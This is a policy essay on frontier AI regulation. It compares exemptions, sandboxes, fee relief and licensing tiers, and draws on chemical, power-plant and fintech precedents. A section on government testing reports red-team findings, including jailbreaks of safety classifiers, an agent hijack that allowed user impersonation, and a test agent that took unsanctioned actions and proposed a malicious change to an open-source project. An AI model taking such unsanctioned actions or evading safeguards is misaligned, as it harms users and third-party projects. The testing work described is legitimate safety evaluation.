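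The American chemicals law of 1976 exempted far more products. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979. By 1994 the inventory held about 72,000, according to GAO, so the agency had reviewed only about one in seven as new chemicals. The EPA could order tests on an old chemical, but the agency, not the manufacturer, had to do the costly work of obtaining the data. GAO told Congress that by 2006 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to give 90 days' notice first, even if it was a safer substitute for an old one.

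Frontier AI has far fewer products already on the market. CSIS counted about eighteen models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and an authority could examine them all within a year or two.

### Why old plants run longer

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) reviews what economists know about rules that are stricter for newer equipment. In the basic theory, a firm buys a machine if the machine's earnings, after maintenance, will cover its price, and scraps it once maintenance costs rise to match its earnings.

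Suppose a machine costs $100 and its yearly maintenance bill starts at zero and rises steadily by $2 a year, so that maintenance over T years adds up to T². Interest is zero, and competition keeps profits at zero. If the machine earns R dollars a year, then

R × T − T² = 100 and R = 2T

In the first equation, lifetime earnings cover the machine's price, and in the second, the machine's life ends when maintenance costs reach earnings. The solution is a ten-year life and earnings of $20 a year. If a rule adds $44 to the cost of new machines only, firms won't buy them until earnings can cover $144, which requires $24 a year and a 12-year life. Owners of exempt machines then run them two years longer and earn $4 a year more, without paying the $44.

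That extra income lasts only if something holds back new entrants, and Stavins argues that stricter rules for newcomers do so. This helps explain why incumbents often support such rules. Legislators also have a reason to favor them, because factories that haven't been built yet have no workers who vote.

Coal-fired power stations provide some of the best evidence on exempting existing equipment from new rules. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required large new boilers to have a permit and, in effect, a scrubber to remove sulphur dioxide, but exempted existing boilers unless their owners substantially modified them. Permits for new coal boilers took an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014. Legislators expected the old boilers to retire after about 30 years, but more than 40 per cent of those active in 1977 were still operating in 2018.

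*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) compares boilers exempt from new rules with regulated ones. Exempt boilers were 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive any given year, an 84 per cent reduction in the average chance of retirement, and ran for about 800 more hours a year. The paper estimates that they would have emitted a third less each year under the new rules.

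Exempt boilers were also older, so the exemption was not the only difference between them and regulated boilers. But the rules varied with a boiler's size and use, which helped the researchers separate the effect of the exemption from the effects of other differences. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, by Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues, covers coal-fired plants in 31 countries from 1962 to 2012. According to Bialek and colleagues, it found that plants retired later where the rules for old and new plants differed more.

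The effect on pollution is less consistent. A study that Stavins cites found that regulation raised the age of American power plants by more than 22 per cent between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions.

### Whether short model lives solve the problem

Stavins expects the harm to be greater for equipment that lasts longer, and AI models don't last long. One estimate he cites suggests that the harm was temporary even for cars. Stricter American standards for new cars in 1981 reduced sales by 2 to 5 per cent over five years, because drivers kept their old cars. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1 per cent over the first four years, then fell below what they would have been without the standards. A frontier model typically leads for about seven weeks, so customers would probably abandon an exempt model much sooner than drivers scrap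 an old car.

This is a good reason not to worry much about the commercial effects of exempting a single version. The safety problem can last longer, because people may still find ways around an old model's safeguards, and published weights cannot be withdrawn.

The short lives of models already on the market are much less reassuring if the exemption covers updates. Suppose a licensing law with a 90-day review takes effect on 1 January. An incumbent already sells a model that completes 18 per cent of the 200 cyberattack tasks used earlier. It releases updates on 1 March, 1 June, 1 September and 1 December, each using a tenth of the original training compute and adding 6 percentage points to the score. Tern finishes its first model, which completes 14 per cent of the tasks, on 1 March and launches it on 30 May, after a full review.

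| Exemption covers | Reviews the incumbent needs that year | Reviews Tern needs | Best score of an unreviewed model on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original version | 4 | 1 | 18% |
| The family | 0 | 1 | 42% |
| The company | 0, even for an entirely new model | 1 | 42% or more |

Under the family exemption, officials review the weakest model on the market but not one that completes three times as many attack tasks. Tern's wait costs it $215 million on the earlier figures. If each update is worth a quarter as much as the incumbent's new model in that calculation, skipping four reviews saves the incumbent $960 million.

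The incumbent also has a reason to keep patching its old model even when a new one might be better and safer, much as utilities kept their old boilers. It may be able to do this for a long time, because developers can now improve a model considerably without repeating the original training run.

### Four remedies

An end date, a cap on modifications, a power to call in old models and a single test for everyone would each narrow the gap between the incumbent and Tern. They take effect at different times in the example.

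| Remedy | When the incumbent first needs a review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| End date after one year | The following 1 January | All four updates escape review |
| Cap at a third of the original compute, counting all updates together | 1 December | It may discourage safety retraining |
| Cap at a 10-point rise in the test score | 1 June | The developer may train for the test |
| Call-in of risky old models | Whenever officials ask | Officials may not notice the risk |
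| Same test for all | 1 January, or when its turn comes | Old models fill the queue |

An end date should take effect automatically, as the EU's does. The device exemption, by contrast, continued for any type of device that the FDA had not yet acted on. But the incumbent in the example could release eight updates before a two-year deadline. For a company licence, the equivalent would be a provisional licence that expires unless the company passes an inspection.

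A cap on modifications has to count them together, because none of the incumbent's updates would come near a third of the original compute if officials judged each one separately. The FRONTIER Act leaves its definition of a substantial modification open. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

Power plants show how a badly chosen cap can do harm. Stavins notes that a major modification ended a plant's exemption, so owners had a strong reason to avoid upgrades, even ones that would have reduced pollution. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found that stricter enforcement reduced investment at vulnerable plants, with no discernible effect on emissions. A cap based on test scores should do less harm in AI, because a developer can retrain its model to refuse dangerous requests more often without raising its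 score on tests run with the safeguards off.

Requiring old models to be reviewed is practical when there are so few, but the chemicals law shows that developers should have to produce the evidence. Officials also need enough staff. Even after Congress strengthened that law in 2016, the EPA missed most of its deadlines for reviewing existing and new chemicals, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could suspend an old model still in use, but only if the catastrophic risk is imminent.

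Holding models already on the market to the same test as new ones removes the incumbent's advantage. Adding safety equipment later often costs more than building it in for products such as boilers, but AI models can sometimes be updated quickly. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 and had it back on sale within three weeks. The cost of adding safeguards later is a much stronger objection for models with published weights, which the developer can no longer change.

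A single test could still hurt Tern by making it wait in a queue. If officials review one model at a time, each review takes 30 days, and ten old models are ahead of Tern's, Tern waits 330 days for its review to finish. Officials could avoid this by reviewing new models first and letting the old ones stay on sale until their turn, unless one looks dangerous enough to call in.

If the authority doesn't have the staff to test every old model, the legislature could combine the other remedies. Old models would go on a register at once, and each would lose its exemption after a year or when its test score rose by 10 points, whichever came first. Officials could require a review sooner. In the example, the incumbent would need its first review on 1 June, two days after Tern launched.

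## Sandboxes, fee relief and other help for entrants

Ending an incumbent's exemption puts Tern on equal terms, but Tern still has to pay for its own review and wait for the result. Governments have tried to reduce the expense and delay for newcomers, most often with a regulatory sandbox, which lets a firm test a product for a limited time under relaxed rules and official supervision. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, announced the first one in 2015. By 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

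### From application to exit

The FCA originally took firms in groups, with two six-month test periods a year. An applicant had to offer a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers, and show that it needed the FCA's help. The applicant also had to have a test plan and a way to protect customers and compensate them if something went wrong. In the first year, 146 firms applied and 41 reached testing.

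Each accepted firm had a case officer, who helped it design the test and apply for a restricted authorisation. The firm could then sell to a small number of customers while reporting regularly to the FCA. After six months it filed a final report and left the sandbox. Many firms then applied for full authorisation.

Sandboxes differ in what they relax. Some grant a restricted authorisation, which is a licence that permits less than a full one. Under the EU's AI Act, participants must still meet the Act's requirements, but officials may not fine them for breaches if they follow the agreed plan and the officials' guidance in good faith. Participants remain liable for any harm their tests cause to others. Some American programmes go further and waive the requirements.

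### What the British sandbox did for start-ups

*Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examined whether joining the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise money. The FCA accepted 118 firms in five groups between 2016 and 2019. The researchers compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that would join in a later group. Comparing them with ordinary start-ups could have been misleading, because the FCA chose firms it thought promising. The main sample had 56 firms.

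A firm's chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points after entry, compared with an average of 6.1 per cent. The amount raised rose by about 15 per cent, or $700,000 on an average deal. A second comparison, with 158 similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same result.

The 15 per cent figure is less reliable because firms raised nothing in about 94 per cent of quarters, and the researchers added one to every amount so that they could take logarithms. With that many zeros, the percentage depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or thousands of dollars. Estimates using other statistical methods also show a significant gain, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

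Most of the gain came in the first two quarters, when firms had barely finished testing, so investors were apparently responding more to the FCA's decision to accept a firm than to its test results. The gain was larger for young firms, and more of the new investors were American. Both findings fit this explanation, because investors would otherwise know little about young firms or firms abroad. The case officer's advice probably helped too, since firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in law or finance and presumably needed the advice less.

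The published version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that sandbox firms were significantly more likely to survive, though the researchers' summary doesn't give the size of the difference. Over a fifth of participants had gone out of business by 2021, according to eMarketer's *More than one fifth of fintechs in the UK regulators sandbox* (2021), but that figure is hard to interpret without the failure rate of similar firms outside the sandbox. Selection is a particular concern with survival rates, because an agency that picks firms with good plans is also picking firms that are likely to survive anyway.

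To separate selection from the effect of taking part, Hellmann and colleagues matched each participant with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same year and industry. Participants had more employees than these matches and were 4.6 percentage points more likely to raise money in a given quarter, but they did no better after entering the sandbox than before. This suggests that the gap came mostly from the selection of better firms.

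But their funding sample had only 38 participants, and the estimate is imprecise. The change after entry could plausibly range from a fall of eight points to a rise of nearly six, which includes the 3.1 points that Cornelli and colleagues found. In the earlier study, start-ups may have applied when they were ready to launch, which is also when they would have looked for investors anyway. Their funding showed no upward trend before entry, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Selection probably explains much of the gap between participants and other firms, and acceptance probably explains some of the rise in funding after entry.

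Hellmann and colleagues also found benefits for firms outside the sandbox. Two or three quarters after a start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in its industry, and after a year more of them raised money. This may be because newcomers can copy what an earlier firm agreed with the regulator. For example, an early crowdfunding platform got the FCA to let investors certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. An AI authority could encourage such copying by publishing what it agrees with each participant.

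### The EU's AI sandboxes

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox or share one. The 2026 amendment moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working sandbox and 16 countries had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk AI systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to write public guidelines.

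Officials have three months to decide on a sandbox application, according to Blue Note Logic's *Detailed arrangements for, and functioning of, AI regulatory sandboxes*. A 90-day wait would cost Tern $215 million, so it would have to apply while its model was still training. The Commission's draft rules would make participation free for small firms and let authorities recover their costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

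When a firm leaves a sandbox, officials give it a report on what it did and learned there. The bodies that later assess its product must take this report "positively into account", which could shorten the assessment. A shorter assessment may help an entrant more than the sandbox's protection from fines.

The neighbouring articles add other help. Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data for some public-interest projects. Article 60 allows firms to test some high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox, with their informed consent under Article 61. If officials don't respond to the test plan within 30 days, the firm may usually go ahead. Article 62 gives small firms priority access to sandboxes and lower assessment fees.

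The amendment extends much of this relief to "small mid-caps", according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These companies have fewer than 750 staff and either turnover up to €150 million or a balance sheet up to €129 million. Tern could qualify before its first sales, despite having spent $500 million on a model.

Marcelin warns that developers may choose the country with the least strict sandbox. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendment also lets the EU's AI Office open a sandbox for the whole Union. This would let officials in one place observe the larger developers.

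### Utah, Texas and the SANDBOX Act

Utah's AI programme, which began in 2024, lets companies negotiate agreements that lower their fines or give them time to correct a violation. These agreements normally last 12 months. The first was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. Another lets Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, with doctors checking the first 250 in each class of drug.

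Texas opened its sandbox programme in January 2026. Participants can test a system for up to 36 months without some of the licences they would otherwise need, and must report every quarter. The state attorney general can't prosecute them for breaking a rule the programme has waived, but the programme can't waive the state's central AI bans, such as the one on systems designed to encourage self-harm.

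Senator Ted Cruz, who blocked Warner's bill in September 2026, had introduced a bill for a federal sandbox, the SANDBOX Act, a year earlier. It would let AI developers apply to the White House science office for waivers from federal regulations (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*). A waiver would last two years and could be renewed for a total of up to ten (LegisLetter, *S. 2750*). The bill was still a proposal in February 2026, when AGORA recorded its text (*SANDBOX Act*, 2025).

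Cruz said a sandbox is "not a free pass" because participants must still obey other laws, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, feared that the White House would favour large companies that could afford political influence, according to *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*. Smaller rivals would then have to follow rules from which the large companies were exempt.

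For now, the bill would do little for Tern, because the main American duties on frontier models come from states. The bill could matter more if Congress created a federal licence. A draft covered "licensing, or authorization requirements", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Draft bill from Ted Cruz would establish a federal AI sandbox* (2025), so the White House might be able to waive an agency's rules on who needs approval. To prevent this, a licensing statute would have to rule out such waivers.

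### A sandbox for frontier models

Most of these programmes serve companies that apply AI to a particular job, and they limit harm by limiting the number of customers. A payments app with 500 users can lose only those users' money, and the firm can set aside enough to repay them. But if one of Tern's first 20 customers uses its model to attack a water system, the small number of customers doesn't limit the damage, and Tern couldn't pay for it. Waiving a rule against catastrophic risk during the test would remove that protection when officials know least about the model.

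A frontier sandbox should therefore keep the rules on security, containment and incident reporting, and help entrants meet them. Suppose Tern joins in October, shortly before it starts training. A case officer explains which tests the authority will want, and inspectors check the data centre over the winter. In mid-December Tern begins testing partly trained versions of its model in an isolated government facility. On the earlier figures, Tern saves $140 million if this testing completes 60 days of a 90-day review before training ends on 1 March and officials count the evidence towards approval.

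The test facility could also improve safety. The Hugging Face attack started in OpenAI's own test environment, and a challenger might struggle to build a better one. But a facility holding several companies' weights would be an attractive target for thieves, and a mistake in its design could affect all of those companies.

Limited sales during the review would help Tern much less. If it could sell a quarter of what it expected to sell after launch, it would take in $5 million a month while spending $50 million.

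Tern also should not expect the boost with investors that British start-ups got. The average deal in the British study was $4.7 million, and investors putting hundreds of millions into Tern would presumably examine the company themselves. Even if acceptance into a sandbox removed all risk of missing a funding round during a 90-day wait, it would save Tern only $50 million on average, based on the earlier figures.

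Selection could even harm the firms that are turned away. If officials accept two challengers and refuse a third, investors may treat the refusal as a warning, even if the authority was only short of staff. There are so few frontier developers that an authority could offer all of them the same early advice instead of choosing among them.

### Fees, tests, tools and foreign reviews

Fee waivers are the simplest form of help for entrants and usually the least valuable. If a licence application cost $1 million, waiving the fee would save Tern less than 0.5 per cent of what a 90-day wait costs it. Taxpayers or other developers would have to cover the waived fee, much as regulated firms partly fund the FCA's sandbox.

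Publicly funded evaluations save more. If outside testing costs $5 million, a government laboratory that does the testing for free saves Tern that amount and gives officials results they can trust. But the federal testing centre's agreements are with five large developers, which need the savings least. A legislature could reserve part of the laboratory's time for challengers, though incumbents would then wait longer for their tests.

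Some testing and safety tools are already free. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, software for running evaluations, and Meta publishes Llama Guard, a model that screens requests and answers for harmful content. Tern can use such tools on every model it makes, whereas a fee waiver helps with one application. But attackers can practise against a public safeguard. If several challengers rely on the same one, a single jailbreak may work on all their models, so each needs some protection of its own.

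A challenger selling abroad may also have to repeat a review in each country. An incumbent can run American and European applications at the same time, but if Tern has only enough staff for one at a time, it may reach the second market 90 days after the first. Tern would therefore benefit more than the incumbent if the second regulator recognized the first review. The British medicines regulator already does something like this, aiming to decide within 60 days on many drugs that a trusted foreign regulator has approved.

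A country that recognises another's decision also accepts its mistakes. The OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, are more cautious with chemicals. Since 1981 they have accepted each other's laboratory data if the laboratory followed common standards, but each country makes its own decision. A similar arrangement would suit frontier AI better while governments disagree about how much risk to accept. American officials could rely on a British test of a model's hacking ability and still set a stricter limit.

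| Help | Cost it removes | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tools | Building tests, monitors and software to search logs | Notification |
| Fee waiver | Charges for filing and supervision | Registration |
| Public evaluation | Outside testing, and some follow-up questions | Waiting period |
| Sandbox whose evidence counts | Part of the delay after training | Licensing |
| Recognition of foreign tests | Repeating the same tests abroad | Licensing in several countries |

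Under notification, Tern's main expense is finding incidents, so shared software for searching logs is more useful than a sandbox. Under registration, the cost is mostly a charge and a form. Public testing is useful when there is a waiting period, because officials who receive good results on the first day are less likely to ask for more and restart the wait. Licensing justifies the most expensive help. If a sandbox cost the government $10 million for each challenger and saved Tern $140 million by shortening the delay, it would be good value even if only one challenger in ten used the results. Notification involves no such delay, so the same $10 million would be better spent on officials to read the reports.

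## Comparing the tiers on safety and entry cost

Spending $10 million to shorten a licence review makes sense only if the licence is worth having in the first place. To judge that, a designer can compare the safety each tier adds over the one below it with the cost it adds for a company like Tern. The harm that a tier prevents, per model, is roughly

G = p × H × d × a

Here p is the chance that a model is dangerous enough to cause a disaster, and H is the damage in dollars. d is the chance that officials detect the danger, and a is the chance that they can then act before the damage is done. Because the terms multiply, an agency prevents no damage if it finds every dangerous model but can't stop or fix any of them, or if it has a veto but doesn't know how to test models.

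### A worked comparison

The values below are invented, apart from the costs of delay, which come from the earlier example. One model in 100 is dangerous and would do $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion per model. Tern sells access through its own servers. Officials who test models before release detect half of the dangerous ones, and officials who only read the developers' reports detect a quarter.

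| Tier | Detect | Act in time | Harm prevented | Cost to Tern | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 25% | 40% | $100 million | $3 million | $97 million |
| Registration | 25% | 44% | $110 million | $4 million | $106 million |
| 30-day wait with a stop power | 50% | 90% | $450 million | $79 million | $371 million |
| Licensing with a 90-day review | 50% | 100% | $500 million | $219 million | $281 million |

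Reporting prevents some harm because a developer may agree to a request, as OpenAI did in June, and possible victims can repair their systems. A registry makes a model slightly easier to trace. If officials don't act within the 30-day waiting period, they can still suspend a hosted model later, so they fail only if the damage occurs before they suspend it.

Moving from registration to the wait prevents another $340 million of harm and costs Tern $75 million. Moving from the wait to a licence prevents another $50 million of harm but costs $140 million, so the wait is best on these values. The next table shows the same difference, in millions of dollars, when one condition changes.

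| What changes | Reporting | Registration | 30-day wait | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97 | 106 | 371 | 281 |
| Detection falls to a tenth of its former rate | 7 | 7 | −34 | −169 |
| Tern publishes the weights | 22 | 21 | 221 | 281 |
| The agency is slow, and a licence takes 180 days | 97 | 106 | 321 | −134 |
| The agency is fast, and a licence takes 30 days | 97 | 106 | 371 | 421 |

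Reporting is enough if detection is poor. If testing finds fewer than about 11 per cent of dangerous models, and reading reports finds half as many as testing, moving from registration to the wait costs Tern more than the extra harm it prevents. Licensing wouldn't be the best tier even with a perfect test, because it would prevent only $100 million more harm than the wait and cost $140 million more.

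Licensing is the best tier when a developer publishes the model's weights, because officials cannot suspend the model after release. In the table, the assumed chance that they act in time is therefore 60 per cent under the wait and 10 per cent under reporting or registration. On these assumptions, the licence prevents $200 million more harm than the wait.

A slow agency reverses that result. If Tern publishes its weights and the agency's slowness means the wait works only 30 per cent of the time, the wait is still $71 million better than doing nothing, while a 180-day licence is $134 million worse. A fast agency makes licensing the best option even for hosted models, because the licence then costs Tern no more than the wait.

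Nobody can estimate the expected harm accurately, so the thresholds at which the best tier changes are more useful than the totals. With the other values in the first table unchanged, the wait is better than registration once the expected harm exceeds about $220 million per model, and the licence is better than the wait above $2.8 billion.

These sums leave out the incumbent's loss of $640 million when a 30-day wait becomes a 90-day review. They also leave out false alarms. If the tests wrongly fail 5 per cent of safe models, officials will flag about ten safe models for every dangerous one they catch. But Tern's loss overstates the cost to society, because rivals make some of the sales it misses.

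### What government testers have found

Published testing gives some idea of the detection rate. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the fullest account, describes the company's work with two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

From May 2025 through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, the British testers looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them versions of its models with some guardrails removed, let them read the reasoning of the software that monitors users, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the company repaired product settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers. By the end,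 developing an attack that beat all the safeguards took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. They combined these with a trick that hijacks the agent, and could then take over the computer it was using for that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The testers had early access but attacked the system after its release, so a review that ended at launch might have missed both flaws.

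Anthropic had similar help in 2025. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the two institutes tested several versions of the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks and ways to disguise a request in code, and Anthropic changed the classifiers' design in response.

Testers can sometimes report quickly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, though testing may have begun earlier. The work on OpenAI's safeguards took about three months, which suggests that a 30-day review will find less unless officials have access before the 30 days begin.

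None of this gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many dangers the testers missed. UK AISI says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a rule that failed any model with a vulnerability would stop them all. AISI also found that, for some kinds of request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. Officials need to recognise the few flaws that justify stopping a release, and they have published much less evidence that they can do this than that they can find vulnerabilities.

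An agency could measure its own detection rate by asking one team to hide dangerous abilities in some models and another to find them. If the second team found 12 out of 20, the true rate for dangers of that kind would probably be between 40 and 80 per cent. That range is wide, but the exercise would show whether the rate was well above the 11 per cent at which the wait becomes better than registration.

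The testing also worked without a veto. Suppose Tern only had to register, the government tested its model for free, and developers voluntarily fixed 80 per cent of the dangers testers found. That would prevent $400 million of harm for $4 million, a better result than the compulsory wait. But the developers in these accounts had volunteered for testing, and most of the fixes they describe were to safeguards, which a company can improve without abandoning a model. A veto matters more when fixing a danger would mean giving up a launch.

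Testing itself carries some risk. On 28 July 2026 UK AISI discovered that an agent in a cyber test had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Staff ended all test runs within an hour of the alert. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs over four days and found no resulting harm. British testing is voluntary, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has not ruled out making it compulsory.

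### Approval, withdrawal and liability

The tables hold the developer's own testing fixed, but the choice of rule also affects how much a developer tests. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) studies this with a mathematical model of a product that is either good or bad for society, though at first nobody knows which. The firm pays for tests before release, everyone sees the results, and more evidence arrives while the product is on sale.

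A planner acting for society would set three thresholds for her confidence that the product is good. To use invented numbers, she might abandon the product if her confidence fell to 20 per cent, release it if her confidence rose to 90 per cent, and keep testing in between. After release, she might withdraw it if her confidence fell to 40 per cent. An unregulated firm would release the product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad.

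The paper compares three ways to change the firm's behaviour. Liability makes the firm pay for as long as a bad product stays on sale. Withdrawal regulation lets an authority order the product off the market, much like a suspension power. Authorization gives the authority control over both release and withdrawal, as licensing does.

The best choice depends on how much of a good product's value goes to people other than the firm. If the firm keeps all of it, full liability is enough, because the firm gains and loses exactly what society does. If others receive a large share, the threat of liability makes the firm give up on promising products too early, and authorization works better. The paper combines liability and authorization for intermediate cases. Where the benefit to others is large enough, it recommends dropping liability and setting the approval threshold below the one the planner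 would use, to give the firm more reason to keep testing.

Competition tends to reduce the share of value a firm keeps. Tern's customers may therefore gain far more from its model than Tern earns, in which case Henry and colleagues would favour approval with a fairly easy pass mark. The pass mark would be easy relative to the planner's threshold, which could still be very strict for a model that might kill thousands of people.

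Their results depend on withdrawal ending the harm, which is roughly true of a hosted model but not of published weights. They also assume an authority that serves the public and has not been captured. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities that are hard to undo and work out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. For published weights, nearly all the protection has to come from the decision made before release.

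A regulator that acts only after release may also discourage firms from looking for dangers in their products. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides its resources between building a product and investigating its harms. If the authority leaves a product on sale until somebody proves harm, investigating can only lead to a fine, so the firm doesn't do it. Detection under a reporting duty could then be well below the 25 per cent in the table. Letting officials ban a product without proof can give the firm a reason to investigate, and a licence has a similar effect.

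The paper also finds that each firm investigates less when competing to win a whole market, though total investigation can rise because more firms take part. It mainly concerns products that are hard to change after someone discovers a harm, so it applies better to models with published weights than to hosted models.

### Who favours which tier in late 2026

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants something close to licensing. Her plan, in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write safety standards. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. A developer could therefore submit complete paperwork and still fail, though an auditor would make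 that decision. Cantwell argues that advanced AI needs clear standards and continuous testing. She has not published a bill, and an aide told Roll Call that the means of enforcement were still open (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also wants models to pass an evaluation against government standards before public release, mainly because the three leading developers have each retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments. The government would do the evaluations at first, because there isn't yet a market of private assurers. Officials could block a model only in the most serious cases and through a defined procedure, which puts ARI's proposal between the waiting period and a full licence.

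The large developers accept more regulation than they once did, especially disclosure and outside audits. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that the developers and safety advocates already supported both ideas. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments before training and independent tests, with the government able to block unsafe models. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. He thinks progress has to slow enough for safety work to keep up, but he opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

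That wait would burden Tern less than a wait before release, since Tern could sell access in the meantime. The wait might not apply to Tern. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework of June 2026 covered a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. These thresholds are some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules to keep challengers out.

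Advocates of full licensing put the expected harm much higher, or doubt that money can measure it. An essay published by Common Dreams argues that nobody could pay for a catastrophe afterwards, and proposes barring frontier developers from selling shares to the public without a federal licence. Representative Pramila Jayapal's stricter plan would require Congress to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and would require federal approval before high-risk systems are released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). For a challenger near that value, an act of Congress could take far longer than any wait in the tables. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's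 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

According to Tam's *United States*, the Trump administration has largely favoured voluntary, industry-led safeguards. That choice makes sense if the expected harm is small, developers usually cooperate, or delay would let China overtake American companies. It is harder to reconcile with the administration's actions in June 2026, when it restricted two developers' models in what ARI calls a de facto licensing scheme.

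Some Republicans in Congress also prefer self-regulation, but even Senator Cruz has said he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety. Given the table's other values, opposing a reporting duty because of its cost makes sense only if the expected harm is below about $30 million per model. Friedman's argument that mild duties lead to strict ones is a better objection. Earlier in 2026, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, and by October she wanted a mandatory audit before release.
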